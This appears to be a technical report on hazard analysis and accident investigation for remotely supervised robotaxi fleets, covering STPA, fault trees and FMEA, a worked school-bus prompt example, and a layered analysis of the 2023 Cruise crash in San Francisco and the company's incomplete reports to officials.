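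Companies can reduce the pressure on managers by agreeing on thresholds beforehand and writing them into their safety management systems, the procedures they use to find and control risks. One possible rule would suspend freeway driving in every market if two cars entered closed lanes within 14 days. This would have suspended Waymo's freeway driving on 19 April, a month before the Bay Area incursions. In the autumn it would have done so by 5 November, before the three incursions on 9 November. But it is easy to fit a rule to past incidents, so a company would have to test it on other records to see how often it caused needless pauses.

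Fixed thresholds have other weaknesses. Staff may classify an incident so that it does not count, and no list covers every new kind of emergency. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, a rule about crashes would not have triggered a pause, but a limit on waits for remote assistance might have. Managers should therefore be free to stop the fleet earlier than the rule requires. To continue after the rule requires a pause, they should need approval from someone not responsible for ride numbers.

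The rules for resuming matter just as much. Before its engineers finish a fix, a company could specify how many different closures the cars must pass with a specialist at the wheel, and what result would mean the software needs more work. It could then resume one city at a time. Waymo said in June that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May, and it decided for itself when to return. In California, the DMV now makes that decision.

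## Hazard analysis that treats people, software and hardware as one system

A written rule for pausing a fleet covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. *Hazard analysis* means finding out how a system could cause harm before it does. Many of the methods car engineers use start with a broken part, but a remotely supervised fleet can also cause harm while every part works as designed. For example, a car can drive past a stopped school bus even though the camera sent a picture, the remote assistant answered the question on the screen, and the software acted on the answer.

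### Methods that begin with a failed part

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and trace what would happen next. They also give each failure a *risk priority number*, which reflects how likely it is, how serious it is and how easily someone would detect it (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*).

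A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. Engineers start with one unwanted event and divide it into causes, joined by AND if all of them have to occur and by OR if one is enough. If two causes are independent, their probabilities combine simply:

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)*

*P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))*

An engineer who knows how often a modem and its backup each fail can use the AND rule to estimate how often a car loses both.

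The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as built but not well enough, such as a working camera that cannot pick out a stop arm against low sun.

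Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues argue in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) that following ISO 26262 does not by itself make a product safe, because hazards also arise when nothing malfunctions. Koelln (2023) likewise finds that the hazard analyses in ISO 26262 are no longer enough on their own for autonomous vehicles.

Remote workers fit awkwardly into these methods. In a fault tree, a worker usually appears as an event with a probability. Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, drew a tree for a control centre failing to notice that a vehicle needs to stop. Five of its seven basic events concern software, hardware, maintenance or mobile coverage. The other two, labelled "human", are the operator misjudging the vehicle's state and the operator not following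 the procedure. The tree has no branches below these two events to show why a competent person might do either.

Under ISO 21448, a worker's mistake can count as foreseeable misuse. The term fits a passenger who climbs into the driver's seat, but not a remote assistant who misunderstands a badly worded prompt, because the assistant is using the tool as its designers intended.

A single probability can also hide a shared cause. The low sun that stops an ADS from recognising a school bus may also degrade the image the remote assistant sees. Multiplying their separate error rates would then make a joint mistake look much rarer than it is. The same problem arises with two assistants who see the same blurred image.

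A careful analyst can include a shared cause, like the sun, in a fault tree. Human reliability methods such as THERP, which comes from the nuclear industry, also adjust the probability of an error for working conditions. But the analyst has to think of the shared cause first, and a tree that stops at "human error" gives little help in identifying it.

### Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different account of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, whether because a part broke or because working parts interacted badly.

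*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces STAMP to three ideas from systems theory: constraints, which are limits on behaviour; levels of control, each of which sets limits for the one below; and process models. A process model is a controller's representation of what it controls. The controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, uses the model to choose commands and updates it from feedback. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), for example, the software that moves a surgical robot sends commands to the motors and updates its model of the instruments from the joint positions it receives.

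A controller with a wrong process model can give a command that would have been right if the model had been accurate. In a person, the process model is a mental model, and it depends heavily on situation awareness. STAMP therefore describes this kind of error in the same terms whether the controller is a remote assistant or an ADS.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. It has four steps:

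1. Analysts name the *losses* they want to prevent, such as a death, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint.
2. They draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command and look for *unsafe control actions*. A command can lead to a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
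4. They work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how the hazard could come about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two kinds: those in which the controller gives an unsafe command, and those in which the controlled process does not receive a command or carry it out properly.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Hard braking is right when a child is in front of the car, but may be dangerous when there is nothing ahead and a lorry is close behind. Analysts therefore have to state the context for each unsafe control action, which is much of the work.

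### A control structure for a driverless fleet

The table shows a simplified control structure for a company that uses remote assistance. In a diagram, each row would be a loop, with commands going down and feedback coming up.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Company management | Permits, limits on where cars may run, demands for information | Crash reports, recall reports, counts of stopped cars |
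| Company management | Control centre | Staffing, training, certification, wording of prompts | Waiting times, error reviews, complaints from staff |
| Company management | ADS | Software releases, maps, road closures | Vehicle logs, fault reports |
| Control centre | Remote assistant | Assigned requests, procedures, breaks | Answers, handling times, reports of unclear prompts |
| Remote assistant | ADS | Answers, lane choices, proposed paths | Prompts, live video, the drawing of the scene, the planned path |
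| ADS | Vehicle | Steering, braking, acceleration | Speed, position, sensor data |
| Emergency services | ADS and control centre | Hand signals, road closures, instructions by phone | Hazard lights, the car's movements, replies on the hotline |

Even before the third step, an analyst can look for loops with missing feedback. An assistant who moves on to the next request may never learn how the last answer turned out, and so can hold a wrong belief for months. A police officer who gives a hand signal may not know whether the ADS has recognised it.

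An automated driving system (ADS) takes commands from several controllers. A remote assistant may tell it to go while a police officer tells it to stop, and each command may be sensible given what that person knows. *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, by Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee, applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to two loops that link remote drivers, dispatchers and vehicle automation. The analysis found familiar difficulties, such as poor situation awareness, but also "poorly synchronized and misaligned control", which nobody would find by studying the driver or the software alone.

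The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* includes an analysis of automated quarry vehicles in which a remote operator sends a message to take over a vehicle from the fleet control software. Losing the message creates no direct hazard, because the software stays in control, but an unintended message can be unsafe. A fault list that records only lost messages would miss unintended ones.

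### The school bus prompt, worked through

The question that a Waymo car sent in Austin, "is this a school bus with active signals?", can illustrate the method. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", and some of the scenarios below may be unrelated to that answer.

The loss is the death or injury of a road user. Two hazards matter most:

- H1: the car passes a stopped school bus while its signals are active.
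- H2: the car stands in a traffic lane for longer than it needs to.

Without H2, a car that never moved would satisfy the analysis. The control action is the assistant's answer, and the table gives one example of each type of unsafe answer.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The assistant gives no answer while the signals are active, and the ADS acts on its own wrong guess | H1 |
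| Wrongly given | The assistant answers "no" while the signals are active | H1 |
| Given on a stale scene | The assistant looks before the red lights come on, and the "no" arrives after they have | H1 |
| Left in force too long | The bus drives on and stops again, and the ADS still applies the earlier "no" | H1 |

Each type has a counterpart under H2. For instance, if a correct "yes" stays in force after the bus has switched off its lights, the car is left blocking the lane.

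Only the second row requires a mistake by the assistant. In the last two rows, the answer was true of the scene the assistant saw, so a reviewer who compared it with the recorded picture would mark it correct.

The next step is to ask why an assistant might answer "no" while the signals are active. Low sun can wash out the red lights in the video, compression can blur the stop arm, and a flashing light may look like a reflection in a frozen frame. The assistant may not realise anything is missing, because a bus with washed-out lights looks much like a bus with its lights off.

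The problem may instead be the prompt, which is a two-part question and leaves the assistant to decide what "active" means. An assistant in a hurry may answer a slightly different question, such as whether the bus is in the car's way.

Workload can make either problem worse. After dozens of routine requests with the same answer, an assistant may respond from habit. If managers also judge staff by how quickly they answer, the assistant has a reason not to rewind the video. The cause then lies with the people who chose the response-time target, two levels up in the control structure.

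Training affects what the assistant expects to see. An assistant may believe that only traffic behind the bus has to stop, or may be misled by other cars driving past the bus, as some did in Austin.

Finally, the ADS may give the answer too much weight. If it treats "no" as final, it may ignore red lights that its own cameras detect a second later. It may also treat a statement about a bus as permission to drive.

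STPA also requires analysts to consider how an assistant's correct answer can fail to have the intended effect. For example, the assistant may answer "yes", but the software attaches the answer to a different bus, or the network delivers two messages in the wrong order. Another rule in the ADS may also override the answer, much as Waymo's rule against blocking priority vehicles led cars to leave stopped school buses in autumn 2025.

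Analysts then turn the scenarios into design constraints, such as these:

- The ADS must keep the car still until it has a valid answer or its own sensors clearly show that the signals are off.
- The assistant's screen must show how old the picture is and offer the answer "cannot tell", which the ADS must treat as "yes".
- The prompt must ask about the lights and the stop arm separately.
- The ADS must discard an answer if the lights, the stop arm or the bus's position has changed since the picture the assistant saw.
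- Each answer must apply to one bus at one stop and expire when the bus moves.
- The ADS must not act on a "no" while its cameras still detect flashing red lights, but must send the request to another assistant.
- Managers must not set a time target for these requests, and must have someone check every "no" against the recorded video.
- Training must include scenes in which other drivers illegally pass a bus.

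Only the last of these is meant to improve the assistant. The others change the tool, the software or the way managers run the control centre, so they would still help when a well-trained person makes a mistake. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Many of the hazards they found in a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays came from mistimed actions and misread system states, so they wrote requirements that rely less on people getting the timing or interpretation right.

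Several of the constraints make H2 worse. If "cannot tell" counts as "yes", a car with a dirty camera may wait in its lane long after the bus has switched off its lights. The analysis reveals this conflict, but engineers still have to decide how long the car may wait and what it should do afterwards.

### Studies of remotely operated road vehicles

*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) is the most detailed published example for remote driving. It analyses a car that a person drives over a mobile network with a steering wheel, pedals and camera images. It covers two losses, harm to people and damage to property, and four hazards, such as not keeping a safe distance from nearby objects.

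They looked for contexts systematically, using a procedure by John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson. They listed five conditions: whether the car is moving, where other traffic is, how slippery the road is, whether signs or lights apply, and whether the lane's curvature is changing. Traffic has four possible values and the others have two each, so there are 64 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) to check for each command.

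Hoffmann and Diermeyer identified 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. For one of them, not braking for an object ahead, they found 27 causal factors. Six concern the driver's mental model and what distorts it, and nine concern the cameras, other sensors and video encoding. The network, the interface software, the display and the driver's training account for three each. Delay is not among the 27. They identified it when they analysed braking too late, which shows why each type of unsafe control action needs separate analysis.

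One hazard analysis of remote driving deliberately left existing safeguards out of its model to avoid overlooking better solutions. It also left out junctions, the company's management and any automated driving system (ADS). *Human-Factor focused Application of STPA to Remotely driven Vehicles* (Hans, Radlak and Adamy, 2024) concentrated on the human side of the same task. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe and Brettschneider) used human reliability and socio-technical analysis to examine how to organise it.

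Ma and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied something closer to a robotaxi company. Their imaginary fleet has 100 to 300 Level 4 vehicles, a control centre and a maintenance centre. Remote staff monitor the vehicles continuously and can send commands but cannot drive. The team combined four techniques:

- Diagrams of how a trip can unfold, with more than 100 events and 41 outcomes.
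- Models of who does what at the same time, with more than 200 tasks.
- Fault trees for 13 failures, with more than 120 events.
- An STPA model with 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback.

Together these yielded 43 hazards and 912 failure modes. From them, the team selected 20 hazard scenarios involving remote operation and derived more than 60 measures a company could take. The top priorities include training remote supervisors, giving them suitable working conditions and managing organisational change. The team also proposed a "Fleet Operational Design Domain", in which a company would run its cars only where it could rely on the wireless link, even if the ADS could drive elsewhere. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) published the method in a journal as *Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets*.

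This is the best available attempt to analyse a whole fleet, but its model treats remote staff mainly as a second line of defence. In its example of a trip without passengers, the operator steps in after the ADS fails to notice a problem or respond properly. In Austin, the ADS had stopped correctly, and a person's answer set the car moving. The closest of the 20 scenarios, in which a control centre fails to send the correct command for a safe stop, describes this poorly. None of the 20 covers many vehicles requesting help at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout the following year.

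The hazards also depend on the assumption that operators monitor the cars continuously. In the imaginary fleet, an operator who fails to notice that a car needs to stop is a hazard. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars between requests, so an analyst there would instead have to examine the ADS's decision to ask for help. A company therefore cannot copy another fleet's list of hazards without checking that the two control structures match.

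### Why the counts are hard to compare

Two studies of vehicles without remote operation offer a comparison for these numbers. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues applied STPA to a fully automated car under development at Continental, a German parts maker. *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) analyses vehicles that coordinate by radio.

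| Study | System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Diermeyer | Remotely driven car | 4 | 17 for the brake command | 27 for one unsafe action |
| Ma and colleagues | Robotaxi fleet with remote staff | 43 | Not counted separately | 912 failure modes, from four techniques |
| Abdulkhaleq and colleagues | Fully automated car | 176 | 27 | 129 scenarios |
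| Oscarsson and colleagues | Cooperating vehicles | 7 | 98 | Not counted |

The Continental analysis lists 44 times as many hazards for a fully automated car as Hoffmann and Diermeyer list for a remotely driven one, mostly because the analysts wrote hazards down differently. One of the Continental hazards includes its cause: the car "lost steering control because it received wrong ego longitudinal torque". Hoffmann and Diermeyer follow the handbook, keeping causes out of the hazards and looking for them in the fourth step. They would have recorded something like "the car leaves its lane" once and listed the wrong torque signal among its causes.

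A company that reports hundreds of hazards has not necessarily been more thorough than one that reports four. An outsider would learn more from the control structure than from the number of hazards, because a missing controller or loop usually means the analysts never considered its hazards.

### How shipping approaches control centres

Engineers in shipping face a similar problem, because people on shore monitor some automated ships and take control when necessary. Neurohr and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, report that existing approaches treat remote control as a function of the ship. Engineers therefore analyse the control centre as part of each ship, and have to repeat much of that work whenever the centre takes on another type of ship.

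One proposal for ships is a database of technical and human hazards for a generic control centre. An engineer would reuse the entries and study only what changes with a particular ship. The idea would also suit robotaxis, since one centre may serve several types of vehicle and dozens of cities. It is still a concept, and it depends on well-defined interfaces between centre and vehicle. If a new vehicle shows the remote assistant a different picture or handles the assistant's answer differently, some of the old entries no longer apply.

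Maritime research also offers some evidence about the choice of method. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review by Zhou and others of hazard analyses for automated ships, in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. In another review, by Thieme and others, only two studies examined this link. One used STPA, and the other combined brainstorming with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. These reviews cover only what analysts chose to do, so they do not show that other methods could not have covered the link.

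Shipping has gone further than road transport in including the control centre in a standard hazard analysis procedure. Analysts using a tool commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency list the situations in which the centre must intervene, the information it needs and the technical means of intervening. They also judge whether the operator could intervene, given their response time and workload. A robotaxi company could answer the same questions for every type of request, but its answers would differ because the operator of a ship in open water often has far more time than the operator of a car in traffic.

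### Does STPA find more?

Users of STPA often report that it finds hazards that older methods miss. In a study of over-the-air vehicle software updates, Lee and Madnick (2021) applied an STPA-based method and a competing method, CHASSIS, to the same cases. They found more hazards and more effective requirements with the STPA-based method. They also checked both sets of results against a past vehicle hack and judged that the STPA-based recommendations would probably have reduced the risk.

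Checking a hazard analysis against a real attack is better than counting the hazards it lists, because a longer list may just contain more trivial entries. But the check is weaker if the analysts already knew about the attack, because they could easily find its cause. For the same reason, an analysis of the school bus prompt written after the Austin incident is not evidence that STPA would have prevented the incident.

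Hoffmann and Diermeyer's study allows a slightly fairer check because it appeared four years before the first of Tesla's reported crashes under remote control. One of those cars hit a barricade and another hit a hidden tree stump. Both crashes fit the unsafe control action of not braking for an object ahead, for which the study lists 27 causes, including an object outside the camera's view. The analysis covered these crashes in advance, but an experienced engineer might have done so without the method. Only a comparison between teams using different methods on the same system could show how much the method contributed.

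Oscarsson and colleagues found flaws in their vehicles' software architecture while drawing the control structure for STPA, and the developers corrected many of them during the analysis. STPA can also begin before engineers have chosen any parts, whereas an FMEA usually requires a list of them. A company could therefore analyse a remote-assistance prompt before anyone writes the software that sends it.

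### Dependence on the analyst

The first three steps of STPA give analysts a clear procedure, but the fourth depends much more on who takes part. Oscarsson and colleagues held workshops with four to six people and gave them lists of common causes to work from, but still described the step as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of anything else. They concluded that its completeness depends on the participants' expertise and imagination. People make the same criticism of older methods.

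For a remotely supervised fleet, this is a reason to include working remote assistants, dispatchers and police officers in the workshops. Engineers may not know that assistants find a prompt ambiguous, or that the assistants have stopped reporting the problem because earlier reports changed nothing.

Procedures such as Thomas's generate combinations of conditions so that analysts do not have to imagine each one, but they cover only the conditions on the list. Hoffmann and Diermeyer give 64 combinations, none of which includes a pedestrian stepping off the kerb as a separate case. They acknowledge that more detailed conditions take more time and make it harder to be sure the analysis is complete, especially in cities.

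Analysts also decide where the system ends. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning and found that most modelled only the system in operation. If an ADS fails to recognise a school bus because its training data contained too few examples, the cause lies in a loop that these studies leave out. Qi and colleagues extended the control structure to include data collection and training. At Motional, the same extension would include the people who review path plans before the company uses them for training.

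### Too many results

Hoffmann and Diermeyer stress that the method generates a lot of material even for a simplified system. If all 17 unsafe braking actions had 27 causes each, the list for one pedal would have 459 entries. Many causes recur, however, and Hoffmann and Diermeyer linked these to the existing entry instead of writing a new one. Their numbering had reached only 38 by the twelfth unsafe action. Reusing entries slows the growth of the list, but the links between causes and unsafe actions still multiply.

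Long lists create their own safety problem, because a company with 900 entries has to decide which to deal with first. Rating the entries does not always help. Ma and colleagues rated their 20 remote operation scenarios from 1 to 5 and gave ten of them a 5 and eight a 4. They deliberately overestimated risks where they were uncertain, which is reasonable for one hazard but gives a manager little basis for choosing among 20. Oscarsson and colleagues had the same difficulty with the ISO 26262 scale and gave nearly all their constraints the strictest level, D.

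### Adding probabilities

STPA does not estimate likelihood. Chen, Jiao and Zhao (2020) point out that most international safety standards require a risk evaluation, which STPA alone does not include.

Defenders of the method reply that reliable probabilities often do not exist. Engineers can test thousands of modems to find a failure rate, but nobody has published how often a remote assistant misjudges a school bus, and that rate would vary with the prompt, the screen and the shift. An invented number can make a serious design flaw look negligible. Many constraints are also worth adopting whatever the probability. For example, a company does not need to know the error rate to require that an assistant's answer about one bus not be applied to the next.

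This reply is convincing for cheap design changes. It is weaker when safety measures compete for the same staff or make cars wait longer in traffic, because a company then needs at least a rough idea of how much each measure would improve safety.

Engineers have combined STPA with other methods in several ways. Chen and colleagues put STPA results into an FMEA template, which adds a risk rating and more detailed causes at component level. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use the losses and hazards from STPA as input to the ISO 26262 risk assessment, then return to STPA to look for unsafe control actions. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, ranks STPA results with risk priority numbers, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) develops a way to rank unsafe control actions for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Others have combined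 STPA with fault trees or methods for estimating human error.

A ranking based on expert scores is still opinion, but STPA can also show a company which data to collect. The loss scenarios divide errors by their conditions, and the total error rate is then a weighted sum:

*P(wrong) = P(clear picture) × P(wrong if clear) + P(poor picture) × P(wrong if poor)*

Suppose 95% of school bus requests come with a clear picture and assistants get one in 1,000 of these wrong, while the other 5% come with a poor picture and assistants get one in 25 of these wrong. The overall error rate is about three in 1,000, and poor pictures cause two-thirds of the errors. Training that halved the errors on clear pictures would reduce the total by about 16%. A "cannot tell" button that prevented nine in ten errors on poor pictures would reduce it by about 61%.

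These numbers are invented, but a company could replace them with real ones if its reviewers recorded the picture quality, prompt wording and queue length for a sample of both right and wrong answers.

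## Explaining accidents across people, software and organisation

Hazard analysis is done before an accident, whereas crash investigators work backwards from the harm and have to decide where to stop looking for causes. Many stop at "human error", which identifies who did the wrong thing but does not explain why it seemed right at the time. The usual remedy is to retrain or replace the person, which leaves the next worker with the same screen, prompt and time pressure. Hindsight makes the label tempting because investigators already know which detail on the screen mattered.

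An inquiry can also stop too early at "software error". On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise completed, places the defect in the collision detection software. This is accurate but does not explain why nobody at the company called an ambulance, why managers rated the crash as minor for two hours, or why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

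### Methods that go further

*Causal Analysis based on System Theory* (CAST) applies Leveson's accident model, STAMP, to an accident that has already happened. Analysts describe the events without judging them and draw the control structure that should have prevented the loss. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given its process model and feedback. They then look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

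Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, devised the AcciMap method in the 1990s. Analysts draw a one-page diagram with layers for government, regulators, the company, its managers, the people doing the work, and the equipment and surroundings. Arrows link each decision or event to the ones it made possible, so a reader can trace a crash back to a budget or a law. The method has no fixed list of causes, so much depends on the analyst's judgement.

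Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS) for American military aviation. Analysts use it to sort causes into a fixed list of categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Because analysts use the same categories for every accident, a company can look for patterns across hundreds of accidents. But the categories describe people, and an automated driving system's misclassification of a pedestrian does not fit easily into any of them.

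Erik Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) starts with how work is ordinarily done. Analysts describe each function, such as answering a request, by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then look for ways normal variation in several functions could combine to create danger. The method would suit an analysis of the San Francisco blackout, in which a rise in requests and slower answers made each other worse.

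*Task analysis* breaks a job into steps and records what each step requires. *Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely a person is to get a step wrong. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues describe such methods in *AV-PsySafe* as ways of assessing how errors or mental overload contribute to hazards. An accident inquiry can also use these methods to test whether a person had enough time to do what it expects of them.

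### The crash at Fifth and Market

Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors to find out what they knew and what they told officials. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the software's behaviour.

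At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's first contact with her.

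| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The ADS commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
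| 5.8 s | The ADS detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi moved off because its software recorded the collision as a side impact. The laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before contact, so the software placed her beside the car. The car therefore looked for a place to pull over, whereas after a frontal collision with a person it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

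Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The ADS did not have to recognise the object as a person, because its collision rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Cruise's engineers had therefore allowed a car to drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian, provided the impact was at the side. Under that rule, a wrong impact location and a wrong map label were enough to cause the dragging.

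It is less clear whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but its own calculation is hard to reconcile with this. Braking would have prevented contact if it had begun at least 0.78 seconds before impact, so the ADS had about 2.1 seconds after the first collision to react. A human driver often needs two to three seconds to respond to a surprise at night and would probably have hit her too. But the robotaxi did much worse than a person by driving on afterwards, which Exponent accepted an attentive driver would not have done.

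### What the remote staff saw

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. They did not watch the cars continuously or drive them. The robotaxi sent them a three-second video within seconds of the impact, and they connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds. According to notes of a later interview, one assistant saw the woman land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over.

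A simple task analysis shows that the remote assistants were not to blame for the dragging. The car waited a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving off. If an assistant connected five seconds after impact, less than four seconds of movement remained. In that time the assistant would have had to understand the scene, decide that the car must stop and send a command. According to British government figures, even people inside a vehicle can need far longer than that just to take back control.

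The remote staff had time to call for help. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the timelines from the two reports, finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called 911. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's voice link to tell the remote staff to keep it still.

At 9:49 p.m. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as "Sev-1", a minor collision, based on the remote staff's description. It is not known why people who had seen a pedestrian run over called it minor. They may have been describing the damage to the car, or choosing from a short list of labels. Quinn Emanuel learned who the assistants were only after Cruise had announced mass layoffs, and then one declined an interview and the other did not reply. According to Fortune (2024), the investigators could not determine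 exactly what the remote team saw.

### How the news reached managers

The on-scene staff also had evidence of the dragging. One contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi. Instead of posting the pictures on the usual messaging channel, he brought his phone to a Cruise building, as instructed. He thought the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m.

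A full 45-second video from the car's cameras had become available nine minutes earlier. Cruise's system alerted staff only when all of the car's data had uploaded, so nobody posted the video to the crisis team until 6:28 a.m. One engineer had already examined data held by the remote assistance centre and told the crisis channel at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

That was more than six hours after the remote assistants had connected to the car. Managers had raised the crash to the highest severity level at about 11:30 p.m. and paged up to 200 more people, but there is no sign that any of them spoke to the assistants. Cruise first interviewed the assistants on 10 and 12 October.

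### What Cruise told the press and officials

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent most of the night trying to correct these reports. They showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging and gave them a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The communications team did not know at first that the statement was wrong, but it kept giving it to reporters on 3 October, hours after a leadership meeting had discussed the dragging.

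Cruise planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the vehicle's second movement the "biggest issue". Nobody mentioned it in the later meeting with NHTSA, and the video kept cutting out because of the presenter's home internet connection. An NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. The presenter said yes, although Cruise did not interview the remote assistants until a week later. The same approach failed with the California DMV.

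It worked only once, when San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon. They noticed the movement and asked to see the video again, up to half a dozen times. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had not seen the full video before.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete, because they omitted the dragging. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the one-day report without knowing about the dragging, and two more senior employees approved it. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's condition. The paralegal took this to cover both questions and filed the report with no updates.

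### The consequences

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

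NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for the incomplete reports and required the company to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Two months later, Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge of submitting a false record to influence an investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

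### The crash level by level

Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent used CAST, but their findings are detailed enough for a CAST analysis. The table starts with the vehicle and works upwards.

| Level | What it controlled | Its process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Steering, braking, response to a collision | The impact was at the side, and the car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop | Reliable detection of a person under the car |
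| Remote staff | Advice to the car, voice link, first description of the crash | A pedestrian had been hit, but the collision was "minor" | Warning before the car moved; questions from managers afterwards |
| Incident managers | Severity rating, paging, gathering of evidence | Minor collision until about 11:30 p.m. | Accounts from remote and on-scene staff; an alert that the video was ready |
| Executives | Fleet operation, press statements, briefings | The Nissan caused the crash, and the press was wrong | Reports of what officials had seen and asked at each briefing |
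| Regulators | Permits, recalls, investigations | The robotaxi had hit a woman and stopped | A clear account of the second movement |

At the lowest level, the ADS had some of the evidence it needed. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The ADS also reacted to the abnormal wheel movement by stopping the car after 20 feet, when it might otherwise have gone on for 100. But it treated the movement as a problem with the car, and it had no rule connecting a recent collision with a wheel that would not turn normally.

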